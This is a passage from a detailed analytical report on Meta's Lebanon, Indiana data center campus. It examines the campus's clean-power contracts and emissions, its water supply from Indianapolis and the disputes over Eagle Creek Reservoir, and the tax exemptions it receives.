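If those farms produced all their power in ten daylight hours, they would make far more than the campus needed during the day and nothing at night. Meta would match 100% of the campus's electricity use on an annual basis but only about 42% on an hourly basis (10 hours out of 24). Meta didn't mention hourly matching in its announcement, so it almost certainly promised annual matching.

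### The four Indiana projects

Bisnow reported that Meta was supporting four new projects in Indiana with a total capacity of 409 MW. The official announcement, published by Clinton County Daily News, says Meta has backed "over 400MW" in the state as part of its goal to match its energy use. Neither names the projects, but four of Meta's Indiana contracts add up to exactly 409 MW:

| Project | Type and county | Meta's share | Status | Data center linked to the contract |
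|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwaters II | Wind, Randolph | 139 MW | Operating since 2021 | New Albany, Ohio |
| Heirloom | Solar, Pike | 60 MW | Operating since 2025 | Jeffersonville |
| Jasper County | Solar, Jasper | 60 MW | Operating | Indiana sites, including Jeffersonville |
| Reclamation | Solar, Gibson | About 150 MW | Under construction, due by 2028 | Indiana sites, including Jeffersonville |

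The wind contract is the oldest. EDP Renewables (2018) announced it four years before Indiana launched LEAP. Zander (2018) reported in *Facebook signs 139MW power agreement with EDP* that much of the power was for Meta's data center in New Albany. The contract lasts 15 years, so it could end around 2036, less than a decade after the first phase opens in Lebanon.

The three solar contracts are newer, but they too were linked to earlier Meta projects. Data Center Dynamics linked Heirloom to Jeffersonville when Meta signed the contract in August 2024. The other two projects belong to Zelestra, a Spanish company formerly called Solarpack. Harmon reports in *Meta and Solarpack sign two agreements to bring renewable energy to Indiana* that the company said they would support Meta's presence in Indiana, "including its recently announced $800 million data center."

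Meta was already talking to Lebanon's mayor when it signed the solar contracts, so it may have had both Indiana sites in mind. But it can use each certificate only once. At 25% of capacity, the three solar projects would produce about 591,000 MWh a year, enough to match a data center that draws 67 MW on average. If the Jeffersonville data center draws more than that, Meta could use all of the projects' output to match it, leaving none for Lebanon.

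Even if every certificate went to Lebanon, the four projects would cover only a small part of its use. Wind and solar farms in the region might average 25% to 35% of their capacity:

409 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.25 = about 0.90 million MWh a year

409 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.35 = about 1.25 million MWh a year

That is 11% to 16% of the 7.9 million MWh the finished campus would use at a 90% load factor. With capacity factors of 35% for the wind farm and 25% for the solar projects, the total is about 1.02 million MWh, or 13% of the campus's use. The share would be higher in the early years, when only some of the buildings are open.

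### Where the rest could come from

Matching the other 87% with solar alone would take more than 3,100 MW of additional capacity, about 20 projects the size of Reclamation. Meta could match it with less capacity by buying wind power, which produces more per megawatt, or nuclear power, which runs nearly all the time.

Meta and Boone REMC have described the plan differently. At the groundbreaking, Peterson promised to put "100% clean and renewable energy back onto the grid," according to Niki Kelly of the Indiana Capital Chronicle, and said this would be new supply from solar and wind projects in the region. But Conley described an agreement that relies on a single carbon-free source. That source could be nuclear, which counts as carbon-free, since a single wind or solar project is unlikely to be large enough. The two accounts could both be true if Meta gets its main supply from one source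 and also backs new wind and solar farms.

The best-known candidate is the Clinton nuclear plant in central Illinois. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the plant's output for 20 years from its owner, Constellation. The contract covers 1,121 MW and begins in June 2027, according to BIC Magazine, a few months before Meta hopes to open the first buildings in Lebanon. Clinton is also in MISO's region, as Converge Digest noted. If the reactor ran at 90% of its capacity, it would produce more than the campus would use:

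1,121 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = about 8.8 million MWh a year

The contract's size, timing and location all fit the Lebanon data center, but that is only circumstantial evidence. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Inks New Long-Term Nuclear, Solar PPAs with Constellation and AES* (2025) reported Meta's statement that the contract would not directly support a specific data center. Tomich's *Meta and Constellation ink 20-year nuclear power deal* (2025) reported that the power would help run Meta's data centers in the region, so the Lebanon data center might have to share it with others.

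Clinton also wouldn't satisfy Peterson's promise of new supply. The reactor has run since 1987, and the deal adds only 30 MW through improvements to the plant. That extra capacity would produce about 237,000 MWh a year, or 3% of the campus's use.

Meta's other nuclear deals are less likely to help Lebanon soon. Meta (2026) announced agreements that could provide up to 6.6 GW, including support for two new TerraPower reactors that would supply up to 690 MW, but not before 2032. Some of the total comes from plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania owned by Vistra, a power company. Their electricity will continue to flow to all customers on the mid-Atlantic grid, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Meta lines up massive supply of nuclear power*, and Lebanon is outside that grid.

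### What will supply the campus physically

Whatever Meta buys, the campus will run on the mix of power available on the grid. Wabash Valley co-owns coal plants in Indiana and Illinois and also uses natural gas, wind and solar power. It described this mix to state regulators without giving percentages (Moore, Taylor and Gardner, 2025). It also bought the St. Joseph Energy Center, a gas plant in northern Indiana, according to Indiana Connection's *Reflecting on 2025, building for 2026* (2025).

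Wabash Valley doesn't claim its wind and solar power as renewable, because it sells the certificates to other organizations. Meta couldn't count that power toward its promise either unless it bought the certificates.

Wabash Valley doesn't expect to need more capacity until the mid-2030s, when it would first need it for winter, according to *Summer Reliability Forum*, a presentation to state regulators by Gardner, Taylor and colleagues (2026). The slides don't make clear whether the forecast includes Meta's campus. If it does, Wabash Valley must expect its existing plants and Meta's source to be enough, which would make a new gas plant for Lebanon less likely. If it doesn't, the forecast offers little information about the campus.

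Wabash Valley's next long-term resource plan could give a better answer. The cooperative files one with the IURC every three years, according to Wabash Valley Power Alliance (2025), and published a redacted version of the last one in 2023, so the next should be due in 2026. The plan could also show how the cooperative expects to serve Meta and still cut carbon emissions by 50% by 2031, the target it set in *A Deliberately Different Approach for a More Sustainable Future*.

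Gas and coal plants produce most of the electricity in MISO's region, and wind and nuclear plants produce most of the rest. Indiana is especially dependent on coal, which supplies a far larger share of electricity there than it does nationally. The national share fell from 38% in 2013 to 14.9% in 2024, according to the Indiana Office of Energy Development (2025).

For emissions, the average mix matters less than which plants produce more when the campus switches on. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually run as much as they can already, so the extra power tends to come from gas or coal. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, and a coal plant emits about 1 metric ton. Without any new clean power, the finished campus could therefore cause emissions of:

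7.9 million MWh × 0.4 = about 3.2 million metric tons a year, if gas supplied it all

7.9 million MWh × 1.0 = about 7.9 million metric tons a year, if coal supplied it all

New wind and solar farms reduce that total because they let gas and coal plants produce less. The four Indiana projects might avoid 0.4 million to 1 million metric tons a year. But the 130 MW of gas engines proposed for the campus's early power could offset much of that reduction. Running at 90% of capacity, they would generate about 1.02 million MWh a year, almost exactly as much as the four clean projects.

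### Coal and gas plants across Indiana

CAC argues that data centers are keeping old coal plants open and causing utilities to build new gas plants. It has good evidence for this in Indiana as a whole, but much less for Lebanon. In February 2026, Inskeep listed these coal plants:

| Coal plant | Capacity | Connection to data centers, by CAC's account |
|---|---|---|
| Schahfer units 17 and 18 | 847 MW | Federal order to stay open cites demand from AI data centers |
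| Culley unit 2 | 90 MW | Federal order to stay open cites the same demand |
| Culley unit 3 | 270 MW | Utility suspended plans to convert it to gas |
| Merom | 1,080 MW | Owner is negotiating to sell power to data centers |
| Clifty Creek | 1,300 MW | Utility is moving about 20 MW of its supply to Indiana |
| Cayuga | 1,040 MW | Duke is studying a sale, possibly to a supplier of data centers |

The federal orders are the strongest evidence. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy require a power plant to run in an emergency. The department used it to stop two utilities, NIPSCO and CenterPoint, from closing the Schahfer and Culley 2 units, which total 937 MW. CAC considers the orders unlawful. The department has its own reasons for wanting to keep coal plants open, but it partly justified the orders by citing data center growth.

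The other connections are weaker. Only about 20 MW of Clifty Creek's 1,300 MW is moving to Indiana, and Duke might sell Cayuga to a buyer with no data center customers. None of the six entries mentions Meta or the Lebanon campus.

Indiana's coal plants were closing quickly before the surge in demand. Utilities retired 5.7 GW of coal capacity between 2012 and 2024 and planned to retire another 9 GW by 2038, according to Indiana Policy Review's *White Paper* (2025). The paper puts demand from proposed data centers at 9.7 GW, slightly more than the coal capacity due to close. It presents the closures as a threat to cheap, dependable power, while CAC fears that utilities will delay them.

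The utilities NIPSCO and Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) also planned about 5.6 GW of large gas plants by 2030 and 7.8 GW by 2035, by CAC's count. CAC calculated that emissions would rise 30% at NIPSCO and 48% at I&M by 2035, even if both closed their remaining coal plants by 2028. Those figures come from the utilities' 2024 plans. In January 2026, state regulators approved a newer plan for I&M that relies less on new gas plants and more on renewable energy, batteries and purchased power, Burke (2026) reported. CAC says its work on the case helped roughly double the plan's renewables.

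MISO's fast track for new power plants has also favored gas. Gas plants made up about half of the first ten projects MISO selected but about 80% of their capacity, according to Thiele (2025), in *Midwest grid operator fast-tracking more natural gas to serve AI data centers*. None of the ten was in Indiana. Among the Indiana projects eligible for the next round, gas made up about 73% of the capacity and batteries the rest.

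The gas engines are the only new fossil fuel generation that public records tie closely to the campus. The Hamilton County Reporter opinion piece *Meta’s data center promises jobs, but at what cost to Hoosiers?* warned that the campus could prolong coal use, but based this on utilities' statements about data centers in general. NIPSCO, CenterPoint and I&M won't supply the campus.

Lebanon could still contribute to the wider problem. Its 1,000 MW is about 9% of the demand CAC attributes to the four largest technology companies in Indiana. When spare capacity is scarce, power plants earn more for being available. Moore and colleagues reported that MISO's price for summer capacity rose from $30 to $666.50 per megawatt-day in 2025. They attributed the increase to a new auction method, plant closures and too little new capacity, and did not mention data centers. But a price that high gives the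 owner of an old coal plant a good reason to keep it open, and another gigawatt of demand would help keep prices up.

### Whether Meta's contracts add clean power

Meta's best reply is that its contracts help developers finance clean power plants. A bank is more willing to lend to a solar project that has a reliable customer for many years. Zelestra began building the Jasper County project after signing its contract with Meta (Zelestra, 2024) and later announced a $113 million loan for it (Zelestra, 2025). This doesn't prove that the project needed Meta, since another company might have bought the certificates.

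The case for Meta's Clinton contract depends on whether the plant would have closed without it. A state program that supported the plant ends in mid-2027, and World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal* reported that Meta's contract essentially replaces that support. Axios (2025) said the deal prevented the plant from retiring in 2027. Preventing a closure would cut emissions as much as building a similar plant. But rising power prices had made Clinton more valuable, so Illinois or another buyer might have kept it open.

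Meta seems to be paying extra to keep the plant running. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Meta pays about $70 per MWh, roughly $20 more than the plant could earn in the Illinois market, Utility Dive reported. For 8.8 million MWh a year, the extra cost would be about $177 million.

Critics say a matching claim can hide a new fossil fuel plant. In Louisiana, Meta plans to match its power use with clean energy while its utility builds gas plants for the campus. An analysis published by RealClearWire (2025) called that deal "a low bar" but acknowledged that the additional solar power would benefit customers if Meta paid for it.

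Researchers disagree about how companies should count clean power. In modeling at Princeton, annual matching did little to cut emissions in the long run, because developers would have built much of the same cheap wind and solar power anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions more but cost more, since companies had to pay for batteries or for plants that run at night.

In October 2025, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose accounting rules most large companies use, proposed requiring companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power that could plausibly reach them. Meta belongs to a group of companies that would rather count the emissions each project avoids. Under that approach, a solar farm that displaces coal in Indiana would earn more credit than one in California, where solar power is already plentiful at midday.

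Hourly matching would hardly change the 13% figure for Lebanon, because the four projects could never produce more than 409 MW at once and the finished campus would nearly always use more. The location rule might matter more. Facebook said it wanted new projects "on the same power grid" as its facilities, according to Smart Energy Decisions' *Facebook signs wind PPA in Indiana* (2018). If it followed that policy for New Albany, then Headwaters II is on the PJM grid, and its power might not count for a campus in MISO. Without Headwaters II, the three solar projects would cover about 7.5% of Lebanon's use.

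Clinton would do well under an hourly rule because it runs day and night, but it would still add little new power. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Meta signed in 2026, requires companies to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centers need, according to Exponent (2026), but an existing plant or a new gas plant would apparently qualify.

Amazon may take a more direct approach in Indiana. *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026) reports that if the utility AEP builds a proposed 960 MW nuclear plant there, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running it. A similar contract for Lebanon would make Peterson's promise of new supply much easier to verify, though a nuclear plant would probably take until well into the 2030s to build. Meta could add wind, solar and batteries sooner.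 If it published a list of the projects it assigns to Lebanon, others could check that it isn't counting the same power for Jeffersonville.

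## How much water the campus will take, and from where

Meta says its cooling system will use no water for most of the year. CAC says the campus will be able to use up to 8 million gallons per day by 2031. Both could be right if that is the most the campus may take on a hot day. Lebanon can't supply that much itself, so the water will come from the Indianapolis system through an expansion of about $560 million, which the utilities expect companies in LEAP to repay.

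### Why a closed loop can still need water

In a closed loop, liquid flows past the chips, absorbs their heat, and carries it to equipment that releases it outdoors. In cool weather, fans can do this by blowing air across the pipes. The liquid stays sealed inside, so the system needs very little new water after the first fill.

On a hot day, the outside air may be nearly as warm as the liquid, and fans alone may not remove enough heat. Many systems then spray water on the pipes, or on pads that cool the incoming air, because water absorbs a lot of heat as it evaporates. The liquid in the loop keeps circulating, but the evaporated water is lost. Meta promises "zero water for a majority of the year." It doesn't explain how it will use water on the other days, but the most likely use is evaporative cooling.

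A rough calculation shows how much water this could take. Evaporating a gallon absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Suppose the finished campus drew 900 MW, its average at a 90% load factor, and evaporation removed all the heat:

900 MW × 24 hours = 21.6 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day

21.6 million ÷ 2.5 = about 8.6 million gallons a day

CAC's 8 MGD is therefore a realistic maximum for a gigawatt campus that cools almost entirely by evaporation on the hottest days. If fans or refrigeration did some of the cooling, the campus would need less water.

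Saving water on site can also mean using more of it elsewhere. CAC points out that closed-loop cooling takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, and many power plants need water. Melissa Scanlan, who directs the Center for Water Policy at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, raised the same concern in coverage of Meta's Louisiana campus: "Ironically, you might be using more water." CAC says a 2,600 MW gas plant for Amazon's Indiana data centers would consume an average of 16 MGD. At that rate, a gigawatt of gas power would consume about 6 MGD, or 2.2 billion gallons a year. That is about three times what the Lebanon campus would use on site in 90 days at 8 MGD. The actual amount depends on which plants produce the power, since wind and solar farms use almost no water.

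### Where the 8 MGD figure comes from

CAC says Meta "will be able to use up to" 8 million gallons a day by 2031, but doesn't cite an agreement or permit for the figure. The wording and date suggest that the city has reserved this amount for Meta, because the new supply from Indianapolis should reach its full size in 2031. If so, 8 million gallons a day is the most Meta could take, and its actual use could be lower.

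Lebanon reserves water through "pre-allocation" agreements. A developer pays a refundable 10% deposit to hold a certain amount, but can't use it until the new supply arrives. Mayor Gentry described this as putting "people's names on gallons of water in our tank," according to an AI-generated summary of a city podcast, Citizen Portal's *Lebanon outlines pre-allocation deals, capacity targets and timeline tied to LEAP growth* (2026). The council's 2024 incentives for Meta included reserved water, so CAC's number could be checked against Meta's agreement with the city, which should also show whether 8 MGD is a daily peak or an average.

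Either way, the amount is large for Lebanon. The city's wells pumped an average of 1.9 million gallons a day in the year to July 2024, based on monthly totals in Lebanon Utilities' *Wholesale Water Supply* (2024). Meta could take more than four times that on a hot day.

The Lebanon campus's average water use over the year could be much lower. The Center for Water Policy cites reporting that Meta's Louisiana campus will use an average of 1.5 million gallons a day. That campus is bigger than Lebanon's and in a warmer place, though its cooling system may be different.

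### Meta's share, Eli Lilly's and the city's

Meta is only one reason Lebanon needs more water. In September 2024, Lebanon Utilities forecast needing another 15 to 25 MGD over ten years. The forecast gave separate totals for LEAP and the rest of the city, but none for Meta, which the city had not yet named. The table adds CAC's figure for Meta and, from Inside INdiana Business' *Potential water project poised to deliver 25M gallons a day*, a figure for Lilly's second investment.

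| User | Expected demand | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lilly's first plants | 0.86 MGD on average, 1.35 MGD at peak | Lebanon's existing wells |
| Lilly's second investment | At least 0.5 MGD | New |
| Meta | Up to 8 MGD, by CAC's count | New |
| All future LEAP demand, including the two rows above | 10–15 MGD | New |
| City growth outside LEAP | 5–10 MGD | New |

If CAC is right, Meta could take about a third of the 25 MGD and more than half of LEAP's share. Homes and businesses elsewhere in Lebanon account for another third or more of the forecast, so Meta is not responsible for the whole project. These shares are approximate because the figures mix averages and peaks.

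Meta's demand would also be unusually seasonal, peaking in hot weather, when residents water their lawns and rivers often run low. Pipes and treatment plants have to be big enough for that peak, even if Meta takes no water for the rest of the year.

### From the Wabash River to Indianapolis

Lebanon sits between the valleys of the White River and the Wabash River, and water naturally flows away from it, IBJ reported. The IEDC first explored pumping up to 100 MGD through a 35-mile pipeline from aquifers beside the Wabash, near Lafayette in Tippecanoe County. The idea set off nearly two years of argument over regional water rights. Kerwin Olson, CAC's executive director, said the state had "put the cart before the horse" and urged it to pause LEAP, according to Public News Service (2023).

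By mid-2024, Lebanon had run short of water for new development. Its system could supply 4.6 MGD, and the city had already promised nearly all of that to existing customers and approved projects. In June, Gentry announced that the city couldn't support more commercial or housing development until it found another source. Lebanon Utilities compared the options:

| Source | Likely supply | Time needed |
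|---|---|---|
| More wells in Lebanon | 1–2 MGD | Not given |
| New wells in Clinton County | 3–5 MGD | 4–8 years |
| Wells beside the Wabash | Enough for the whole forecast | 5–10 years |
| New reservoir on Sugar Creek | 5 MGD | 20–25 years |
| Indianapolis system | Up to 25 MGD | First water in January 2027 |

The utility also asked the nearby city of Frankfort for up to 3 MGD, but Frankfort declined.

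Lebanon rejected the Wabash as a source because companies considering LEAP wanted water as soon as possible, and Indianapolis could provide it sooner. An early study by the engineering firm Intera had found that the Wabash aquifer could supply central Indiana without harm to the aquifer or the river, although further tests were still under way.

The district may also need less water than the state once planned for. Gentry told Inside INdiana Business that the Wabash pipeline made sense if LEAP attracted a very large user such as a semiconductor factory. He thought central Indiana might still need the pipeline eventually.

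After the plan changed, Indianapolis city-county councillor Dan Boots complained at a public meeting in February 2026 that the state had paid for many studies of the Wabash but that "we've seen none for this project," according to WFYI's *Utilities answer questions about LEAP district, Eagle Creek water deal* (2026).

### The $560 million program

In late 2024, Citizens Energy Group (Citizens), the Indianapolis water utility, agreed to supply Lebanon Utilities, which will distribute the water to LEAP and the rest of the city. Citizens already sells water to eight other communities. (It has no connection to the Citizens Action Coalition.)

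The headline figures are maximums. Steve Berube, Citizens' director of water production, told the February meeting that average flows would be about half as high. On that basis, the delivery schedule in Lebanon's 2024 engineering report would look like this:

| Date | Maximum flow | Average flow |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2 MGD | About 1 MGD |
| January 2028 | 10 MGD | About 5 MGD |
| August 2029 | 17.1 MGD | About 8.6 MGD |
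| January 2031 | 25 MGD | About 12.5 MGD |

The increase to 10 million gallons a day should come around when Meta hopes to open its first phase. A delay of a few months might not matter much in winter, but the first buildings could need the water by the summer of 2028.

Citizens Energy Group is building pumping stations, storage tanks and about 52 miles of water mains, and expanding two treatment plants. It needs about 475 easements to run pipes across other people's land. According to Citizens, work on the larger plant expansion, White River North, was under way by January 2026, and crews had started on several of the mains by August. McCoy (2026) reports in *Fight over water for LEAP spreads to Hendricks County* that opposition spread in October to a proposed pumping station and two tanks west of Indianapolis.

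The $560 million covers only Citizens' part. Lebanon also needs new mains and a much larger sewage system. Its costs include $71.7 million for the second phase of its water project, $214.9 million to expand its wastewater plant, $103 million for a pipeline to return treated water, and about $60 million for sewers in LEAP. With Citizens' share, the total is about $1 billion, excluding the first phase of Lebanon's water project.

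### Who repays the loans if a tenant leaves

Indiana is lending Citizens the money through its Drinking Water State Revolving Fund, which uses federal grants to offer low-interest loans. Citizens' board approved borrowing up to $700 million. Under the plan, LEAP companies will pay Lebanon Utilities, which will pay Citizens a wholesale price high enough for Citizens to repay the state.

Existing customers in Indianapolis have strong protection on paper because the loans are non-recourse, so the state can't make Citizens cover them from its other income. Lebanon Utilities says the project won't raise its own customers' current rates and that charges within LEAP will repay the loans. Lebanon passed a separate water rate ordinance for the district in 2024.

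Neither utility explains who would pay if Meta left early. To see how much could be at stake, assume that the $560 million carries 3% interest over 30 years and that Meta pays for 8 of the 25 MGD:

Total repayments = about $29 million a year

Meta's share = 8 ÷ 25, or about $9 million a year

If Meta left after ten years, about $136 million of its share would remain unpaid. Lebanon could raise rates for Lilly and other LEAP companies or find a new customer for the water. Otherwise, the state's loan fund would probably absorb the loss and have less to lend to other towns.

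Lebanon's own borrowing is a more direct risk to its residents. The Indiana Finance Authority's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) for the $71.7 million phase says that user rates "may need to be analyzed to determine if adjustments are required" for repayment. This may be standard wording, and any adjustment could apply only to LEAP, but it offers less assurance than the utility's promise that current customers won't pay more.

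If Lebanon charged by the gallon and Meta took 8 MGD for 90 days and nothing for the rest of the year, Lebanon would collect about a quarter as much as it would from a customer that took 8 MGD every day, though both would need the same pipes. As with electricity, a minimum bill and a guarantee from Meta could solve this. Part of Meta's infrastructure spending in Lebanon is for water, and if that money replaces borrowing, it could reduce the amount at risk.

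### The Eagle Creek withdrawal contract

Eagle Creek Reservoir, in northwest Indianapolis, supplies drinking water and is the center of a large city park. Its shallow mudflats feed migrating birds, so residents worry about the level and quality of the water.

Citizens plans to draw the 25 MGD from its whole network of rivers, reservoirs and wells, not just from the reservoir, and no pipe will run directly from Eagle Creek to LEAP. Its withdrawals from the reservoir would rise from about 10 MGD to between 11 and 13 MGD, or about 14% of the water that passes through on a typical day, according to Citizens Energy Group's *Citizens-Lebanon Water Supply Program* (2026).

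Citizens' contract with the city of Indianapolis, which owns the reservoir, already allows it to withdraw up to 19.8 MGD, 6.8 MGD more than it plans to take. Citizens is also adding 6 MGD of capacity at the treatment plant beside the reservoir, at least twice the increase it expects in average withdrawals.

Drought would strain the supply most, and a percentage for a typical day is a poor guide to it. The reservoir fell several feet during the droughts of 1988 and 1989. But Citizens says that in 2025, during central Indiana's first extreme drought since 2012, it maintained the levels of Eagle Creek and two other reservoirs by drawing on a former quarry that holds more than 3 billion gallons. That would be enough to supply Lebanon's full 25 MGD for about 120 days, but Indianapolis would want the same water. Lou Ann Baker, a member of the park's advisory committee, asked whether Lebanon would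 keep receiving water while Indianapolis was under restrictions. A new contract could include terms for this.

The 50-year contract was due to expire on July 1, 2026. The city's Board of Public Works extended it for a year, with annual renewals possible through 2031, Mirror Indy reported. The city says it won't negotiate a long-term replacement until it finishes reviewing the reservoir. If the review takes several years, the 19.8 MGD limit could remain in place until the Lebanon program reaches full size.

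The choice of reviewer was contentious. The board voted 4–3 in May to pay up to $108,000 to a firm led by Jack Wittman, a hydrologist and former vice president at Intera, which has worked for Citizens and the IEDC and studied water supplies for LEAP. Wittman told the board he had only answered questions about how much water was available and "wasn't making any kind of development decision," according to Mirror Indy (2026). City staff said they would struggle to find a water expert who had never worked for a utility. Publishing the data and methods would let other hydrologists check the work, but the city doesn't plan to take public comments on the report.

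### Treated wastewater

Lebanon now releases its treated wastewater into Prairie Creek, which drains toward the Wabash. If it released the water imported from Indianapolis there too, that water would permanently leave the White River basin. According to Lebanon Utilities' *Amendment to the Preliminary Engineering Report* (2025), the supply agreement requires the city to send the imported water back to keep the two watersheds in balance. Prairie Creek is also too small for the extra flow, since another 25 million gallons per day would more than triple its median flow.

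The engineers proposed a 16-mile pipeline to the north end of Eagle Creek Reservoir that would carry an average of 15 million gallons a day, with a peak of 25 million. The Hoosier Environmental Council objected that this part of the park is among the most sensitive bird habitats in the area, and that nobody had studied the environmental effects of the withdrawals or the wastewater (*Eagle Creek Reservoir and Upper White River Watershed Being Tapped*, 2026). Residents fear that phosphorus would feed toxic algae and industrial chemicals could reach their drinking water.

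Citizens replies that Lebanon will have to meet state and federal limits, and that Citizens will treat all drinking water to federal standards whatever enters the reservoir. These safeguards depend on regulators knowing what to test for. Boots pointed out that LEAP's future tenants, and therefore their chemicals, are still unknown.

In a partial concession to opponents, Lebanon Utilities (2026) announced on May 1 that it was reviewing discharge sites outside the park and that the location in its engineering report would not be the final one. The new sites are also in the upper White River watershed, so treated water could still reach the reservoir. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management will decide whether to allow the chosen site.

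Lebanon's schedule shows the return pipeline opening in January 2029, two years after the first water deliveries from Indianapolis. Until then, the imported water will end up in Prairie Creek. Citizens Energy Group describes the creek as a possible long-term discharge site, which is hard to reconcile with Lebanon's account of the agreement.

### The councillors' letter and the lawsuit

In late March 2026, 21 of the 24 members of the Indianapolis City-County Council signed a ten-page letter about the program's environmental risks and lack of transparency. According to ENR's *Indiana Advances $560M Water Supply Plan for Mega Projects Despite Objections*, Boots, who wrote the letter, said he wanted everyone to sit down and talk objectively. Olson of CAC welcomed the letter but said the councillors "didn't get involved when it would have made a difference."

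In an April 10 reply, Citizens' chief executive, Jeffrey Harrison, repeated that the utility's customers wouldn't pay for the program and that it had never discussed supplying more than 25 MGD (Citizens Energy Group, 2026). He also refused to carry out further studies, saying that several independent ones had already shown that Eagle Creek had enough water. This doesn't fully answer the environmental council's complaint, because a study showing that a reservoir has enough water for a utility may not show how birds and fish would respond to changes in it.

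The 25 MGD limit became contentious in March, when Lebanon's council approved a water agreement with the IEDC. Boots said the agreement allowed the agency to ask Citizens for more, according to WRTV's *Lebanon City Council passes water agreement with LEAP Innovation District* (2026). Citizens can refuse, and it says the new pipes couldn't carry more, so deliveries seem unlikely to exceed 25 MGD soon, though Citizens could build more capacity later.

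On December 2, Eagle Creek Preservation, a new nonprofit with Baker as its president, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency and two state agencies in federal court, according to Focal News' *Eagle Creek Preservation Sues EPA, State Agencies Over LEAP Water Project* (2026). The group argues that the state split the program into at least ten pieces and reviewed each one separately, which let it avoid a full study of their combined effects. Federal law generally requires agencies to consider closely connected projects together.

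In one example of this piecemeal review, the Indiana Finance Authority published an assessment in June 2026 of a single 2,700-foot stretch of pipe, costing about $1.6 million, and found no significant environmental impact. That is probably true of the pipe, but the assessment couldn't show the effects of moving 25 million gallons of water a day between river basins.

Eagle Creek Preservation wants the court to halt federal financing and construction while the case proceeds. The agencies declined to comment. A long halt could leave Meta's first buildings short of water in hot weather, because Lebanon's reservations take effect only when the new supply arrives.

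### Testing the promise to restore the water

Meta promises to restore 100% of the water it consumes in Lebanon to local watersheds. Water normally counts as consumed if it evaporates or otherwise doesn't return, so the promise would cover most of the water used in an evaporative cooling system but not water that Meta sends to the sewer.

The only project for which Meta gives a volume would supply irrigation technology to farmers in the Upper Wabash River Basin. Meta expects it to restore 200 million gallons a year for ten years. At CAC's maximum, the campus could use that much in less than a month:

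200 million gallons ÷ 8 million gallons per day = 25 days

The next table shows how the result changes with the number of days the campus needs water, assuming all the water evaporates. It includes a case where the campus uses half of CAC's maximum.

| Days of use per year | Water used at 8 MGD | Share restored | Water used at 4 MGD | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 million gallons | 100% | 100 million gallons | 200% |
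| 50 | 400 million gallons | 50% | 200 million gallons | 100% |
| 90 | 720 million gallons | 28% | 360 million gallons | 56% |
| 182 | 1,456 million gallons | 14% | 728 million gallons | 27% |

The last row is the most that Meta's "majority of the year" statement would allow. The middle rows are more realistic for Indiana, where cooling systems would need the most water in summer. Even then, the campus might use its maximum on only a few afternoons. The irrigation project could cover all of the campus's water use in the early years. If one of six equal phases were open and used a sixth of CAC's maximum, 200 million gallons would cover 150 days.

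Meta will probably need more projects for the finished campus. It will also need to replace the irrigation project when it ends after ten years, since the campus should operate for much longer. Meta is also restoring part of a stream called Deer Creek, but it describes only the benefits to habitat and gives no volume of water.

Irrigation savings are also harder to measure than water through a meter. If better equipment leads a farmer to pump less, some of the saved water might have soaked back into the ground anyway. The river would then gain less water than the farmer stopped pumping.

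A bigger problem is that the farmers in the project will save water in the Wabash basin, while the campus will evaporate water from the White River basin. The two rivers meet only in the far southwest of Indiana, so the savings can't raise Eagle Creek Reservoir or help Indianapolis in a drought. Lebanon's return pipeline can't replace the evaporated water either, because it can carry back only what reaches the sewer.

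Lebanon lies partly in the Wabash basin, so Meta can still call the upper Wabash "local." But most of the people giving up water for the campus live in the White River basin. To replace what they lose, Meta would have to restore water upstream of Indianapolis, preferably in the dry summer months when the campus uses the most.

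## What the public gives up and what it gets

Indiana will waive its 7% sales tax on the Lebanon campus for 35 to 50 years if Meta invests as much as it plans. Lebanon agreed to waive all property tax on Meta's equipment for 35 years and half the tax on its buildings for ten. In return, the campus should bring about 300 permanent jobs, thousands of temporary ones, and up to $9 million a year in payments to the city, on top of the remaining property tax. The state will probably give up much more than the city receives, but it loses the waived sales tax only if Meta would have come to Indiana anyway.

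### How the sales tax exemption works

A business in Indiana normally pays 7% sales tax when it buys a server. A 2019 law removed that tax for large data centers. The exemption covers energy as well as equipment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Indiana EDC Announces Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Program* (2025). To qualify, a company must invest a minimum amount within five years. BillTrack50's digest of the bill lists minimums from $25 million to more than $150 million, depending on the county's population. The company then applies to the IEDC for a certificate that lets it buy equipment tax-free.

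A certificate can last up to 25 years, or up to 50 if the company invests at least $750 million, according to FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 6. Taxation § 6-2.5-15-14*. The IEDC could therefore have given Meta the full 50 years for slightly less than the $800 million it first planned to spend in Lebanon. The agency asked for considerably more. The terms that the Indiana Economic Development Corporation announced at the groundbreaking work out as follows:

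| Total eligible capital invested | Deadline | Length of exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | 6 years | 35 years |
| $3.2 billion | 17 years | 40 years |
| $4.8 billion | 17 years | 45 years |
| $6.4 billion | 17 years | 50 years |

Meta would reach the maximum with $6.4 billion, or 64% of the $10 billion it has announced, and might not need to finish the campus to do so. The state's release doesn't define "eligible capital," but if servers count, that amount would build and equip only about an eighth of a gigawatt of AI computing, at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt.

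The incentives are "performance-based," so Meta can use them only after it has invested and created jobs. The published terms don't include the number of jobs required. They also don't require Meta to build anything, since a company that stops early gets a shorter exemption or none. State law required companies to sign an agreement with the IEDC and report every year, according to Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 6-2.5-15-15*, but lawmakers revised that section effective January 2026.

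### What the exemption could be worth to Meta

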